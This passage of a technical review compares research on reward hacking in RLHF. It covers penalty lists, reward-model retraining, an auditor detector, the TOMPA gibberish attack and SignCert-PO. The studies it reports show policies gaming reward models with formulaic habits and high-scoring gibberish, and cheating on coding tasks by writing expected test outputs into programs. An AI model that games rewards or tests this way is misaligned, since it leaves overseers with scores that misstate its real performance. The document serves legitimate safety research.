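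Without penalties, a few habits came to dominate the policy's outputs. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum where the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

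Dynalize can act only after a habit has appeared. "Okay" spread as fast with Dynalize as without it until a penalty covered it, and the most common habits never disappeared completely. The penalties also deliberately depart from score invariance. Beginning with "Okay" doesn't make a single reply worse, but Baldo and colleagues penalise such habits because they become a problem when most replies share them.

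Under this list, a reply can lose points several times for one habit. A check for duplicates is supposed to prevent this, but at least five of the 20 counselling penalties concern unrequested explanations of a symptom or technique. A reply with one long explanation could trigger all five and lose 2.5 points.

### A retrained model hacked again

Dynalize also produces a list of exploits with examples, which is what the other side of the dispute asks for. Baldo and colleagues used it to retrain the counselling reward model, adding about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. Each new pair combined a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalty with a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs barely changed (78.5% before, 78.6% after).

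The benchmark quality of a policy trained on the new reward model alone again rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. The exploits were mostly different from the earlier ones, which suggests that the retraining corrected many of the errors it targeted and that the policy then learned to exploit others.

The choice of pairs may have weakened the retraining. The preferred replies were in the top quarter by the old model's own scores, so that model probably already ranked many of the new pairs correctly and had little to learn from them. Adv-RM instead builds pairs in which the bad answer outscores the good one. Baldo and colleagues also retrained only once, whereas Wolf and colleagues saw improvement up to the third round.

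A calculation shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's answers contain a habit that earns 2 undeserved points, and another 1% contain a habit that earns 1. At β = 0.5, under the formula for the optimal policy, these habits appear in 34% and 5% of answers. If retraining removes the larger error, the other habit spreads from 5% to 7%, but the total share of answers with undeserved reward falls from 39% to 7%. If the developer then halves β to optimise harder, the remaining habit spreads to 36%. On this account, retraining allows more optimisation before a given amount of hacking occurs, but it doesn't remove the limit.

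*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares retraining with using a separate detector. The researchers trained an attacker against a fixed reward model, together with an "auditor" that learned to recognise the attacks from the reward model's internal state. During policy training, the auditor reduces the reward for answers that look like attacks. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter policy cheated on coding tasks, for example by writing the expected test outputs into its program.

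| Defence | Share of cheating solutions |
|---|---:|
| None | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on their own attacker's outputs | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues say the auditor does better because retraining is a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around. But the auditor is also a one-time fix, because they freeze it before policy training begins. Their result favours a separate detector over retraining, but it doesn't show that a defence has to keep learning. Retraining alone still removed over two fifths of the cheating.

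### Gibberish with a high score

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found large errors in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. Such errors in even a top-ranked model strengthen the case against relying on a fixed reward model. Their attack, TOMPA, trains a language model by reinforcement learning but applies a fixed token substitution to its output before the reward model scores it. The substitution turns ordinary sentences into gibberish, so training favours whatever outputs become high-scoring gibberish.

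| Text | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Random tokens | −3.4 |
| GPT-5 answers | +17.5 |
| Gibberish, substitution across two vocabularies | +33.6 |
| Gibberish, random substitution | +43.8 |

With the random substitution, all 800 outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random tokens never outscored GPT-5, and the attacker's own gibberish averaged −18.2 before training, so the high scores came from the search rather than from the reward model scoring all nonsense highly.

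With the other substitution, Zhang and colleagues truncated the outputs at intervals of 256 tokens. The average was only about +7 at 1,792 tokens but rose above +30 at the full 2,048. A robustness test that used only shorter texts would have missed the problem.

TOMPA used no KL penalty. An ordinary policy also has no substitution step, so it would have to write the gibberish itself, and a KL penalty can outweigh the reward it gains. If a policy always wrote the same string, its KL divergence would be minus the logarithm of the starting model's probability for that string. If each of the 2,048 tokens were about as surprising as a random one, at 10 nats, the penalty at β = 0.01 would be about 205 points, while the highest-scoring gibberish gains only 26 points over a GPT-5 answer. But the published examples are full of repeated fragments, which language models predict easily. At an average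 of 1 nat per token, the penalty would be about 20 points, less than the 26-point gain.

The policy would also have to discover the gibberish. An ordinary policy starts with sensible answers that already score well, and most steps towards random text would lower its score. TOMPA's attacker started with text that scored badly, so exploring could hardly lower its score. The leap over the last 256 tokens makes gradual discovery harder still. TOMPA is therefore strong evidence that a top-ranked reward model contains huge errors, but weak evidence that ordinary training would reach these particular errors.

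Less extreme nonsense is easier for a policy to reach, since Adv-RM's attacker learned to insert it into long answers without any substitution. A stronger KL penalty would give more protection. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) notes that such penalties significantly reduce reward hacking but restrict what the policy can learn.

### SignCert-PO: discounting fragile updates

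*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces SignCert-PO, a method that changes how much the policy learns from each answer instead of restraining the whole policy equally. In a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the sign of an answer's advantage (its score minus the group's mean) determines whether training makes the answer more or less probable. An error that flips the sign therefore pushes the policy in the wrong direction. SignCert-PO calculates how easily the sign could flip.

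If h is an answer's vector and w is the reward head (the reward model's last layer), the advantage is

advantage = w · (h − average h in the group)

If someone changes the weights by a vector of length δ, the advantage changes by at most δ times the distance between h and the group's average. The size of the smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

radius = |advantage| / distance between h and the group's average

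Suppose two answers both score 1 point above the mean, but one lies at a distance of 2 from the average vector and the other at a distance of 10. Their radii are 0.5 and 0.1. The second answer's advantage is more fragile because the answer is an outlier, as an answer that exploits the reward model may well be. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by

weight = 1 − ε / radius

With ε = 0.2, the weights are 0.6 and −1. Training still reinforces the first answer, but less strongly, and it makes the second answer less probable despite its high score. Ono and colleagues set ε separately for each batch so that a chosen share of the answers, between 10% and 50%, gets a negative weight. The method therefore reverses many updates and weakens others.

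This certificate covers changes to the reward model's last layer while the answers stay the same. RS-Del, the guarantee from random deletion, instead covers edits to the input of a fixed classifier. A one-character typo changes h, so it can still move an answer with a large radius to the other side of the mean. The certificate also doesn't cover changes to the rest of the reward model, and a large radius doesn't prove that the score is right.

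The radius still helps predict behavior it doesn't guarantee. Answers with larger radii more often kept the sign of their advantage when the researchers added random noise to all the reward model's parameters (rank correlation 0.72) or to the embeddings of its input (0.67). Their advantages also more often had the same sign under the gold reward model.

In the main experiment, a 1-billion-parameter policy learned to summarise Reddit posts over 2,000 steps. The gold reward model scored its summaries above human-written ones 21.0% of the time after standard training and 60.0% of the time with SignCert-PO. The standard run had reached 55.8% earlier, so most of the gain came from avoiding the later collapse. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy from another model family gained nothing (66.0% against 66.9%). SignCert-PO also doesn't replace the KL penalty, since quality collapsed with either method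 at β = 0.001.

Ono and colleagues also tried an existing method that periodically retrains the reward model to keep it accurate as the policy changes. This raised the win rate of standard training from 21.0% to 57.6%, and that of SignCert-PO from 60.0% to 62.3%, although they ran each combination only once. The result supports Baldo and colleagues' view that the defence should continue during training, though the defence here was retraining the reward model.

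### Comparing the evidence

The studies differ in what they optimised, for how long and who judged the result.

| Study | Trained policy | Training length | Judge of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | 8B, general chat | Standard training peaked at about 80 steps | Two language models and a reward model |
| Wolf and colleagues | 410M, instructions | 6,000 steps in each of four rounds | The reward model that supplied the labels |
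| Baldo and colleagues | 35B, counselling and stories | 200 steps | Language models |
| Ono and colleagues | 1B to 6.9B, summaries and instructions | 500 or 2,000 steps | Mostly the model that supplied the labels |

The number of steps is only a rough measure of a run's length, because the amount of data per step can vary widely. Baldo and colleagues used 512 answers per step, and Bukharin and colleagues used at most 256. A hardened reward model might therefore outlast the ordinary one in Bukharin and colleagues' runs but still fail in a run as long as Baldo and colleagues'. Differences in tasks and policies could also explain the conflicting results.

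None of the four had people rate the trained policies, and results can depend heavily on the judge. When Bukharin and colleagues tested their attack on the smaller Nemotron model, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, DeepSeek-R1 71%, and Llama 405B only 24%. A language model that misses as many bad answers as Llama 405B did could also miss reward hacking in a trained policy.

Other judges supported two of the main comparisons. Gemma-3-27B gave lower win rates than the gold reward model for the 1-billion-parameter summarisers, but still favoured SignCert-PO over standard training (43.7% against 13.3%). For Dynalize, the model that wrote the penalties also judged the counselling sessions and played the patient. Two other judges found an equal or larger advantage, though they rated the same conversations. Dynalize gained 1.14 points on the criterion that covers repetitive and formulaic replies,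 which many of the penalties target directly, but only between 0.19 and 0.35 on the other four.

Language models also judged the policy gains in *reWordBench* and in the experiments of Tamber and colleagues. AdvJudge-Zero used problems with known answers, so it could count the hardened judge's false acceptances directly.
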